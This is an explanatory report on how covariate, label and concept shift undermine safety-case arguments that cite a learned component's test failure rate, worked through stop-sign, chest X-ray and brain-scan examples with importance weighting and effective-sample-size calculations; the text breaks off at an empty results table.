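# Covariate, label and concept shift as unstated premises in machine-learning safety arguments

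## From a test result to a claim about use

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of a machine-learning component's test data and the distribution of the data it meets in use. Makers of vehicles, medical devices and similar systems often argue that a learned component is safe enough by citing its failure rate on a test set. That rate describes the component in use only if the two distributions match in every respect that affects the rate, a condition that safety arguments seldom state.

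Most of these components come from supervised learning. People label inputs with the correct outputs, and a training algorithm adjusts a function until its outputs fit the labels. Developers keep some of the labelled items out of training as a test set. The finished component's measured failure rate is the share of the test set it gets wrong.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use the example of a camera component that labels each picture "stop sign" or "no stop sign", which is simple enough to illustrate most of the theory. They count one kind of error as safety-related, which is when the component reports no sign where there is one and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The vehicle may then cross the junction without stopping. Other errors can also do harm, and Paterson, Hawkins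 and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, mention a car that stops abruptly on a motorway for a sign that applies only to traffic leaving it. A test for missed signs needs only pictures that contain a stop sign, and the failure rate is the number of misses divided by the number of pictures.

### Inputs, outputs and their distributions

Write x for an input and y for its correct output. Four probabilities describe how they occur:

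- P(x) gives how often each kind of picture occurs, such as a wet street at dusk or an empty road at noon.
- P(y) gives the share of pictures that contain a stop sign.
- P(y|x) gives the probability that "stop sign" is the correct output for a particular picture. It is close to 0 or 1 for a sharp picture and may lie in between for a blurred one.
- P(x|y) gives how the pictures with a given correct output look: for stop signs, their sizes, angles, lighting and dirt.

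The joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y). The test distribution is the joint distribution from which the test set was drawn, and the deployment distribution is the one from which inputs are drawn in use. Of the three named types of dataset shift, covariate shift is a change in P(x), label shift is a change in P(y), and concept shift is a change in P(y|x).

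### The safety case and its notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators increasingly ask for one. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and road trials, and must keep monitoring performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

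Many engineers draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The notation's reference text, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), defines six main elements.

| Element | What it holds | In the stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | In use, the component misses at most a share r of stop signs |
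| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to its supporting goals | Argument from statistical testing |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | Report of the test on n pictures |
| Context | Information that defines or limits the scope of a claim | Public roads in Germany |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The test pictures are representative of those roads |
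| Justification | A reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | The confidence bound is a standard method |

Arrows join the elements, and an arrow from a goal to a solution asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish the goal. An author can therefore state a goal about use, attach a test report and omit the assumption in the fifth row, and the diagram will still be well formed. SCSC warns that the notation documents an argument but does not establish its truth. Paterson and colleagues, whose AMLAS method supplies GSN patterns for machine-learning components, add that the arguments in a safety case hold only when their contexts hold.

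### The inference, premise by premise

With the missing steps written in, the argument from the test report to the goal runs as follows.

1. The component missed k of the n stop signs in the test set.
2. The n pictures are independent draws from the test distribution.
3. The deployment distribution is the same as the test distribution, and stays the same for the period of the claim.
4. Therefore, with confidence 1 − δ, the component misses at most a share r of the stop signs it meets in use.

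Premise 1 is an observation that depends on correct labels. Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it seems, because pictures from one drive share a route, a camera and the weather. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general account of this chain, based on the older theory of software reliability. It also notes that 2,000 dependent observations can carry far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Premise 3 is the stationarity premise in its broadest form. A narrower version covers only the part of the distribution that the figure depends on. For the miss rate, that part is P(x|y) for stop signs, since pictures without a sign are not used in the calculation.

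The number r comes from the binomial distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, sets out the method. Suppose the true miss rate were p. Then the probability of k or fewer misses in n independent trials would be

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. This probability falls as p rises. The bound r is the largest p for which it is still at least δ; with any higher rate, so good a test result would have been too unlikely. If the component missed nothing, the bound is at most ln(1/δ)/n, so 3,000 pictures without a miss support a claim of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The 95% refers to the procedure: if developers repeated the test many times with fresh draws, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions.

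Langford remarks that independent draws from the distribution are "the only unverifiable assumption" he makes. It is a large assumption, because he uses the same distribution, D, both as the source of the test items and to define the "true error" that his theorem bounds, which is the probability of an error on a draw from D. Anyone who applies the theorem to a vehicle has two distributions, one for the test items and one for the conditions the vehicle meets in use, and the theorem bounds the error only on the test distribution.

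A little algebra separates the two. Let fail(x) be 1 if the component misses the sign in picture x and 0 otherwise, and let the sums run over pictures of stop signs:

- miss rate under the test distribution = Σ P_test(x) · fail(x)
- miss rate in use = Σ P_use(x) · fail(x)
- difference = Σ [P_use(x) − P_test(x)] · fail(x)

Zhao writes the second line, in slightly different symbols, as the definition of a failure probability in operation. The binomial bound covers the uncertainty about the first line that comes from having only n pictures. The third line does not contain n at all. (If the correct outputs change as well, fail(x) itself differs between test and use, and the difference has a second source, which does not contain n either.)

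Ten misses in 10,000 pictures give an observed rate of 0.1% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.17%. A thousand misses in a million pictures give the same observed rate and a bound of about 0.105%. The larger test estimates the miss rate on the test distribution much more precisely. But if the miss rate in use is 0.3%, neither bound holds there, and the larger test has only made developers more confident in a number that does not apply.

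### Why the third premise is inductive

Collecting more pictures from the same source cannot settle a doubt about premise 3, because the doubt concerns how that source relates to the road. Developers commonly draw the test set from the same source as the training set. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) describes how they divide one body of data into training and test parts, which then resemble each other closely, while their relation to operational data is unknown or implicitly assumed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) adds that a random split can leave the same artefact in both parts, so a component that had learned to find stop signs by a mark peculiar to one camera would pass such a test.

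This is an old problem in philosophy. *Projection and Projectability*, David Corfield's chapter in the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, treats dataset shift as part of the general problem of induction, the problem of what justifies extending a regularity from observed cases to other times and places. Philosophers call this extension "projection". Corfield contrasts training data with data from a later "test stage", which corresponds to deployment in the stop-sign case. The same contrast applies between a test set and deployment, because the test set, like the training set, usually belongs to the observed cases.

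His central example is Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955. Every emerald observed before some time t has been green. The word "grue" applies to things first observed before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far is therefore also grue, so the same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These generalisations conflict for every emerald first observed after t.

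The riddle applies to the camera with little change. One hypothesis is that the component's miss rate is 0.1%. A rival hypothesis is that the rate is 0.1% for pictures taken before next January and 5% for pictures taken afterwards. Test pictures taken before January fit both hypotheses equally well, however many there are. Nearly everyone would reject the rival, probably rightly, but their reason for doing so can't come from the test data.

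Goodman's answer was that words like "green" became established in the language through past successful projections. Corfield gives more weight to what people know about the things themselves. Nothing in mineralogy or optics could link an emerald's colour to the date on which somebody first sees it. By contrast, observers in May, June and July will find all of this year's leaves green, but no one expects the generalisation to hold in November. The two sets of observations have the same logical form, and people can tell which projection to trust only from background knowledge.

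Stop signs fall between emeralds and leaves. An authority fixes their design and has reasons not to change it often, but the light, snow, streets and leaves around them change all the time. Background knowledge can also justify projecting a result across a visible shift. Corfield imagines a handwritten-digit recognition task in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the earlier data and 20% of the later data. The shift is harmless if that pixel has no bearing on which digit it is, but judging that requires knowing something about digits.

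Some readers will object that there is no such thing as "the" deployment distribution. Corfield takes this objection seriously, and notes that for Bruno de Finetti probability distributions only represent states of belief. De Finetti could still express the problem. He might treat the test pictures as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and treat the pictures met in use the same way, but not treat the two collections as exchangeable when combined. Premise 3 then becomes the judgement that the combined collection is exchangeable, which needs just as much support as the original premise.

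Every empirical prediction has this weakness, including predictions about steel beams. Premise 3 can still be supported, but the weakness changes what counts as evidence for it. It would help to know why conditions on the road are stable, or to have records from the roads in question or pictures from other places and later dates. A test set that records the date and place of each picture offers some of this evidence, because developers can check whether the miss rate held steady across years or cities. They are then treating the test set as several sources, and they must still assume that the rate will hold steady in the following year.

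### Operational design domain and operational profile

Engineers usually record something about the conditions of use. An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as types of road, weather, light and traffic. The term comes from automated driving, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to AI systems in general. An ODD covers what can occur but not how often, which requires an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs met in use. Zhao insists on the difference for automated vehicles, whose assessors need probabilities within the ODD as well as a list of possible scenarios.

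Reliability engineers have long known that how often faults cause failures matters more than how many faults there are. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each appeared on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to learned classifiers. It defines reliability by the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random according to the profile, so the same classifier can have different failure rates for different users.

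Kuwajima and colleagues give a small example of a profile inside a domain, with a share for each of four combinations of weather and light. The second column below lists their shares. The third column gives an invented profile for a wet, dark season, and the last column gives invented miss rates.

| Conditions | Share in the test distribution | Share in a wet, dark season | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
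| Fine, day | 40% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 30% | 0.10% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 40% | 0.42% |

The overall miss rate is 0.10% when weighted by the test shares and 0.22% when weighted by the seasonal shares, which is more than double the bound obtained from a million test pictures. The component and its miss rate in each row are unchanged. All four conditions belong to the ODD in both seasons, so the vehicle would still pass a check that it is inside its ODD.

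Kläs and colleagues allow for use outside the intended scope, such as when a vehicle tested for Germany crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. Their calculation includes a separate term for the probability of such use, which is zero in the table's wet-season case.

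## The types of dataset shift

In its broadest form, the stationarity premise is that the joint distribution P(x, y) is the same in use as in the test. This distribution factorises as both P(x)·P(y|x) and P(y)·P(x|y), so an author can split the premise by assuming either that P(x) and P(y|x) stay the same or that P(y) and P(x|y) do. Either pair implies the full premise, so a safety argument needs only one pair.

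In *When Training and Test Sets Are Different*, a chapter in the same book as Corfield's, Storkey (2009) used the first product to describe covariate shift and the second to describe "prior probability shift", another name for label shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) turned these descriptions into formal definitions and added concept shift, which the book had left out.

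| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Stationarity premise that fails | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y∣x) | Each kind of input is as common in use as in the test | More pictures taken at night |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | Each class has the same share in use as in the test | More junctions with stop signs |
| Concept shift | P(y∣x) | P(x), if nothing else changes | A given input has the same correct output in use as in the test | A new law gives an existing sign the force of a stop sign |

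Quantities outside a type's definition can change as a consequence. By Bayes' rule,

P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x),

so when the class shares change, P(y|x) usually changes too. A blurred red shape is less likely to be a stop sign in a district that has few of them. Specialists slip on this point. In their concluding section, Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe prior probability shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) fixed, which contradicts their own formal definition, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define label shift in the same mistaken way. If P(y|x) really stays fixed, P(y) can change only because P(x) has changed, and that is covariate shift.

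Label shift and covariate shift coincide when every input determines its label. P(y|x) is then always 0 or 1 and doesn't change with the class proportions, so a higher share of stop signs among sharp pictures counts as both types. The types differ for blurred pictures, where P(y|x) can change with the class proportions and a component is also more likely to fail.

### Training, test and deployment data

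Most definitions of dataset shift compare "training" data with "test" data, which can mean the data a model receives in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "test" for data from the environment where the classifier will work. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, do the same, but add that the definition extends to a mismatch between all the development data, including the held-out test set, and the population in use. Roschewitz and colleagues also call the incoming data "test" data, but compare them with "reference" data, which represent the cases on which developers validated the model. A safety argument needs this last comparison, between the data used to estimate the failure rate and the data in use.

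Inferring how a component will perform in use from its test results requires no premise about how developers trained it. Suppose they train the stop-sign component entirely on computer-generated streets and test it on a random sample of pictures from the routes its vehicles will drive. The test is fair even though the training and deployment data differ greatly, because the measured miss rate already includes any misses caused by training on artificial streets.

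Suppose they train another component on pictures from the whole year, test it on summer pictures and sell it for use all year. Its training data match deployment but its test data don't, so its miss rate may not apply in January. A check that compares training data with deployment data would pass this component and flag the other one, whose miss rate is sound.

Training data still help explain why a component fails, and training can also make a test unreliable. Castro and colleagues point out that when developers reuse a test set over many development cycles, information from it leaks into training and makes the measured performance unrealistic. The figure is then wrong even for the test distribution.

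### Causal direction

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems where the inputs determine the label (X→Y), and prior probability shift only for problems where the label produces the inputs (Y→X). Their example of X→Y is credit card fraud, since the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is usually Y→X, since a disease produces symptoms.

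The restriction makes sense if a cause can become more or less common without changing how it produces its effect. Pneumonia should look the same on a chest X-ray whether 10% or 50% of patients have it. In diagnosis, P(x|y) describes the mechanism by which disease produces findings, so there is some reason to expect it to stay the same when P(y) changes. There is no such reason for P(y|x), because it also depends on the share of patients who are sick. In an X→Y problem, P(y|x) describes the mechanism, so it is the distribution to rely on when P(x) changes.

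In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explained what causal direction implies for covariate shift and concept drift. Many classifiers predict causes from their effects, according to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), so P(y|x) often does not describe a causal mechanism.

Castro and colleagues test the causal direction by asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the label, but a laboratory result from a biopsy would not. The same photograph of a skin lesion can therefore belong to either kind of problem, depending on whether the label is the laboratory's diagnosis of melanoma or a doctor's visual verdict of "suspicious". This may explain why *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*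 (2024) gives prediction from medical images as an example of X→Y, while Moreno-Torres and colleagues usually put diagnosis under Y→X. Some labels are hard to classify, such as those taken from radiology reports, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

Annotators label the stop-sign component's pictures by looking at them, so editing a picture would change its label but not whether there is a sign at the junction. If a lorry hides the sign, the annotators may write "no stop sign", and the test will count the component as correct when it agrees with them, although the vehicle may then drive across the junction without stopping. A safety argument therefore needs to define y as either the annotators' label or the actual presence of a sign before P(y|x) or P(x|y) can be claimed to be stationary.

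Even when the direction is settled, a mechanism gives a reason to expect stability but does not guarantee it. Castro and colleagues allow for "manifestation shift", in which the same disease appears differently in the anatomy of another population.

### Sample selection and changing environments

Moreno-Torres and colleagues single out two causes of dataset shift, and insist that they are causes and not further types. One is sample selection, in which the data come from the right population but some items are more likely to enter the dataset than others. They write about training data, but the reasoning applies equally to a test set. Let s = 1 mark an item that enters it. Then

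P_test(x, y) = P_use(x, y) · P(s = 1|x, y) / P(s = 1),

and the type of shift depends on what the selection depends on.

- If selection depends on neither x nor y, the test set is a fair sample and there is no shift.
- If it depends only on x, it leaves P(y|x) alone and can produce covariate shift. Developers who discard blurred pictures select in this way.
- If it depends only on y, it leaves P(x|y) alone and can produce label shift. Developers do this deliberately when they give each class an equal share of the test set.
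- If it depends on both, it can produce any of the types, or several at once.

Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example of selection on both the image and the label, and warn that such selection can create associations that do not exist in the population. If the curators kept all scans of sick patients but only the sharp scans of healthy ones, sharpness would seem to be a sign of health.

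The other cause is a changing environment, which for Moreno-Torres and colleagues includes differences of place as well as time. A classifier that maps terrain from satellite data may be trained in one season or region and used in another. Spam filtering is harder, because senders keep adapting their messages to get past the filter and can cause any kind of shift.

A safety case has to deal with faulty data selection and a changing environment differently. Faulty selection is already present during the test, and careful records of how developers gathered the data may expose it. The environment can begin to change after a flawless test, so those records cannot support the premise that the test data will stay representative for the whole period the safety claim covers.

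Several types of shift can also occur at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients and then deployed on ordinary hospital scanners. Image quality, the patients' ages, the appearance of their brains and the prevalence of different tumours all change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set simultaneous changes aside because they considered them rare and "impossible to solve". The hospital example casts doubt on the claim that they are rare, at least for devices that move between sites. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks, and studies a form of shift that includes both.

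### What unlabelled inputs leave open

Inputs seen after deployment usually come without their correct outputs, so developers can see that P(x) has changed but may be unable to tell why. For example, suppose a component reads chest X-rays and, for simplicity, that the only feature of an X-ray is whether it shows a shadow on the lung. The developers test it on 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia (all the counts here are invented).

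| Test set | Shadow | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| No pneumonia | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The component flags every shadow, so it misses 100 of the 500 pneumonia cases, or 20%. A hospital then uses it on 1,000 patients, and 320 of their X-rays show a shadow. Nobody yet knows the diagnoses, and at least three explanations fit the fall in the share of shadows from 50% to 32%.

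| Explanation | Shadow: pneumonia / none | Clear: pneumonia / none | Patients with pneumonia | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 256 / 64 | 136 / 544 | 392 | 35% |
| Label shift | 160 / 160 | 40 / 640 | 200 | 20% |
| Covariate and concept shift together | 192 / 128 | 68 / 612 | 260 | 26% |

Under covariate shift, 80% of the X-rays with a shadow and 20% of the clear ones still come from pneumonia patients, as in the test. Under label shift, 80% of pneumonia patients and 20% of the others still have a shadow. In the last row, both pairs of percentages change. Every row has 320 shadows and 680 clear X-rays, so the hospital's unlabelled data fit all of them equally well. A million more unlabelled X-rays would make the 32% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. If developers assume nothing about the shift, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.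 A pure concept shift would leave the shares of shadows and clear X-rays at 50% each, so the unlabelled data would show no change.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general result of this kind for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. They construct two deployment distributions with identical inputs but different labels. A method that sees no labels from deployment must behave identically on both. To include the correct label often enough for every class under both distributions, it must return larger sets than necessary on one of them. The result applies when nothing restricts how the training and deployment distributions may differ, and they stress that an assumption linking the two, such as covariate shift or label shift, can restore a guarantee.

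*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) calls prediction without any such assumption "clearly impossible". In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture at MIT, Kellis describes a worst case in which every diagnosis flips to its opposite.

Roschewitz and colleagues nevertheless built a method that identifies the type of shift in medical images without labels. It estimates the new disease prevalence, resamples the reference data to match, and compares the images again. If the difference disappears, the method classifies the shift as a change in prevalence alone. If a difference remains, it classifies the images themselves as changed and uses the model's outputs to test whether prevalence has changed too. In trials with 1,000 images, it correctly identified prevalence shifts 95% of the time on average, and mixed shifts 85% of the time.

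This is consistent with the table, because a label shift can only mix the existing classes in new proportions. In the X-ray example, it can produce any share of shadows between 20% and 80%, but not 10%. Whole images have far more than one feature, so there are many more chances to rule out a label shift. But the method considers only prevalence shift, covariate shift and their combination. It doesn't test whether the correct label for a given image has changed, so its result depends on the assumption that there has been no concept shift.

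A modest number of labels would help the hospital more. If doctors confirmed the diagnoses of 100 randomly chosen patients with shadows, they should expect about 80 pneumonia cases under covariate shift, 50 under label shift and 60 under the combined shift. The result would distinguish covariate shift from the other two, but random variation could still make label shift and the combined shift hard to tell apart.

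### Names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues complain that authors use several names for the same idea and sometimes give the same term conflicting meanings. They found dataset shift in general called "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found a definition of covariate shift in which P(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that P(y|x) stays fixed. That definition came from an earlier paper co-written by Nitesh Chawla, one of Moreno-Torres's co-authors.

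Some of the variation in terminology is harmless. Label shift is also called "target shift" or "prevalence shift", and covariate shift is also called "population drift". In Castro and colleagues' vocabulary for medical imaging, "annotation shift" roughly corresponds to concept shift. They distinguish covariate shift from "acquisition shift", which comes from a change of scanner or imaging protocol, but Roschewitz and colleagues treat acquisition shift as a type of covariate shift. Treating it this way is safe only if the correct label for a given image doesn't depend on which scanner produced it.

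Other differences in usage could mislead the reader of a safety case. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, group label shift and concept shift together as "semantic shifts". They define label shift in the usual way, as a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed, but illustrate it with the arrival of a new class, which calls for different evidence. The tested miss rate for stop signs can still apply if stop signs become more common, but a new kind of sign appears in no test picture and so has no tested miss rate. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes and concepts, which excludes a change in class shares alone. Kellis gives a changed meaning of "diabetes" as an example of label shift, but under the definitions in the table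 it would be concept shift.

From here on, this report uses the table's names whatever the causal direction. The wet, dark season from the earlier stop-sign example shows why. Suppose signs are as common as before, but more of the pictures show them on rainy nights. If the sign causes the picture, then P(x|y) has changed while P(y) has not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call that concept shift, although nobody has changed what counts as a stop sign. By the table's definitions it is covariate shift, provided the correct output for each picture is the same as before.

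Label shift usually changes P(y|x) too, but it is still called label shift. "Concept shift" refers only to changes in P(y|x) that a change in class proportions cannot explain. A class that is missing from the training set but appears in the test set is a new class, not a label shift. "Drift" means any shift that develops over time. "Concept drift" is best avoided, because some authors use it for a change in P(y|x) and others for any change at all.

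## Covariate shift

As in the example of the wet, dark season, covariate shift can raise a component's failure rate even though the correct output for each input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the simpler example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

Suppose the stop-sign component gives the wrong output for 1% of daytime pictures and 6% of night pictures, counting pictures with and without a sign (all the figures for this component are invented). Its test set is 90% day and 10% night, but in winter half the pictures come from night driving.

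- Error rate in the test: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%
- Error rate in winter: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%

The rate more than doubles, although no picture has become harder to classify.

Let e(x) be the probability that the component is wrong on input x. The component always gives the same output for x, so covariate shift leaves e(x) unchanged and changes the error rate, Σ P(x) · e(x), only through P(x). Most summary figures change in the same way. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that sensitivity and the false positive rate also average over the inputs of a population, so they can differ between two populations even when the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way in both. Predictive values average over the flagged or unflagged inputs and can change too. Only figures for a fixed input, or for a narrow enough group of inputs, stay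 the same under covariate shift.

### Importance weighting

If developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct the test result without collecting new labels. The method, importance weighting, uses the density ratio w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x), which is how many times more likely an input is in use than in the test. Multiplying and dividing by P_test(x) gives

error rate in use = Σ P_use(x) · e(x) = Σ P_test(x) · w(x) · e(x).

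The last expression is an average over the test distribution, so developers can estimate it from the labelled test set. They weight each error by w(x), add up the weighted errors, and divide by the number of test items. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) prove the identity in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* for any quantity that depends on the input and its label, so it covers more than error rates.

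In a test of 10,000 pictures, the stop-sign component makes 90 errors on 9,000 daytime pictures and 60 on 1,000 night pictures. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, by day and 0.5/0.1, or 5, at night. The weighted total is 90 × 5/9 + 60 × 5 = 350 errors out of 10,000, which is the winter rate of 3.5%.

The density ratio w(x) averages 1 over the test distribution, so the error rate in use minus the error rate in the test equals the covariance of w(x) and e(x) under the test distribution. The error rate therefore rises if the inputs that become more common tend to be harder for the component, and falls if they tend to be easier. Even a very large shift among equally difficult inputs doesn't change it, so a measure of how far the inputs have moved is a poor substitute for an error rate. Białek and colleagues likewise remark that changes in the inputs often have little effect on performance.

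Developers can read the ratio for day and night off the two mixes, but they can't tabulate the probability of every possible picture. The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from test inputs, which needs no labels except where each input came from. If this classifier gives probability h(x) that x came from deployment, the ratio is approximately

w(x) ≈ (n_test / n_use) · h(x) / (1 − h(x)).

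If developers pool 10,000 test pictures with 10,000 winter pictures, the pool holds 1,000 night pictures from the test and 5,000 from winter. A good classifier gives each night picture h = 5/6, so the formula returns 5. Real pictures vary in far more ways than this, and Białek and colleagues warn that the amount of data needed grows with the number of input variables. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that no efficient method can estimate an average under covariate shift in full generality, so an efficient method has to assume something about the densities or about the function it averages.

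### The cost in precision

Weighting makes a test set less informative, because a few items come to dominate the result. In the winter estimate, the 1,000 night pictures supply 300 of the 350 weighted errors. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 10,000² / (9,000 × (5/9)² + 1,000 × 5²) = 3,600.

By this measure, the weighted test is about as precise as a test on 3,600 pictures drawn directly from winter driving. But the measure doesn't account for where the errors fall. Białek and colleagues note that the variance depends heavily on how the weights relate to the model's correctness, and here the errors are concentrated among the pictures with large weights. Calculating the variance separately for day and night shows that the weighted test is only as precise as a test on about 2,350 winter pictures.

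| Evidence | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, uncorrected | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 new winter pictures | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Weighted test, using n_eff = 3,600 | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Weighted test, using the variance by day and night | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| The same, with 4,000 more night pictures | 3.5% | 3.8% |

These bounds use the normal approximation and treat the weights as known. Langford's binomial bound does not apply directly to weighted errors, but developers who want its stricter guarantee can bound the day and night error rates separately at 97.5% confidence and average the bounds, which gives about 4.4%. Based on the last row of the table, labeling more of the pictures with the largest weights may be an easier remedy than repeating the test in winter.

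### When the test set lacks the inputs

Importance weighting requires P(y|x) to be the same in use as in the test, since otherwise e(x) would change too. It also requires every input that occurs in use to have nonzero probability under the test distribution, because the derivation divides by P_test(x). Statisticians call this second requirement overlap.

Suppose the developers tested the component only by day and found 100 errors in 10,000 pictures. The density ratio is 0.5 for daytime pictures and undefined for night pictures. Applying the formula to these pictures gives an error rate of 0.5%, because the sum leaves out the night half of winter driving. If the developers rescale the weights to average 1, as many do, they get 1%. The actual winter rate is 3.5%, but the test data are compatible with any rate from 0.5% (if the component is perfect at night) to 50.5% (if it is always wrong at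 night).

The effective sample size does not show that the test misses half of winter driving. All the weights are equal, so the formula returns the full 10,000. The average weight is more useful because it should be 1, and here it is 0.5, the share of winter driving that the test covers. Rescaling the weights removes this evidence.

A few night pictures satisfy the overlap condition but do little to make the estimate reliable. With ten of them in a test set of 10,000, the density ratio for night pictures is 500 and the effective sample size is about 40. The component has a 54% chance of getting all ten right, which would give an estimated winter error rate of 0.5%. A single mistake raises the estimate to 5.5%. Over many repeated tests the estimates would average 3.5%, but no single test would give an estimate close to that. A limit on the density ratio is therefore useful, and it also limits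 how far the error rate can rise.

Overlap also depends on how finely developers describe the inputs. Hardly any picture occurs twice pixel for pixel, but nearly every large test set includes some night pictures. A coarse description, however, requires the error rate to stay the same across a broader category, such as all night pictures. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that weighting on a few chosen variables corrects the mix of those variables and leaves everything else as it was in the labelled data. Suppose all the night pictures in the test show lit streets, but half of winter's night driving is on unlit roads, where the error rate is 10%. The night error rate is then 8% and the overall winter rate is 4.5%, but weighting by day and night still gives an estimate of 3.5% for winter.

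Sometimes inputs are available but their labels are missing. For example, a hospital may confirm a diagnosis only for patients whom doctors refer for a biopsy. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a shift can look harmless among labelled cases while performance gets much worse in groups whose labels are systematically missing.

### Blurred pictures and failing sensors

Engineers commonly count sensor faults as covariate shift, apparently because a fault changes the recorded data but not the world. Hodge and colleagues list two such causes of covariate shift: blurred camera images, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. But x is the recorded data, and a fault can change what a given value of x means and therefore which label is correct for it.

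The temperature example is not covariate shift by Hodge and colleagues' own definition, which keeps P(y|x) constant. A reading of 30 means a hot day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit. If the system must output whether the road may be icy, the correct output for x = 30 changes with the unit.

Blur can have the same effect by removing the information that determined the correct output. Suppose 1% of the test pictures are featureless grey because of fog, mostly on motorways, and only 5% of those scenes contain a stop sign. The component reports "no stop sign" for every grey picture, so it is wrong on 5% of them, compared with 1% of clear pictures. Then a camera filming ordinary junctions, where 20% of scenes contain a stop sign, begins to fail at random, and 30% of its pictures come out grey. Importance weighting predicts an error rate of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. The actual rate is about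 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%, because P(y|x) for a grey picture has risen from 5% to about 20%.

This calculation takes y to be the actual presence of a sign. If y is instead the annotators' label, every grey picture is labelled "no stop sign" both before and after the fault. The shift is then covariate shift, but the measured error rate leaves out the hidden signs, as it did with the sign behind the lorry. Mild blur doesn't cause this problem, because a legible sign keeps the same correct output. Developers then only need enough similarly blurred pictures in the test set.

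Leest and colleagues measured the effect of a comparable fault, in a data pipeline rather than a camera. Their model predicts which users of a music streaming service will let their subscriptions lapse, partly from how much each user listens. In one scenario, they made less active users more common. In another, they simulated a failed database join that set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. Both changes lower recorded activity, but after the failed join, many of the users recorded as inactive are still listening and are less likely to leave than truly inactive users.

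They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error of the estimates over 30 draws. Optimal transport, the method in the last column, assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but their outcomes have not.

| Scenario | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
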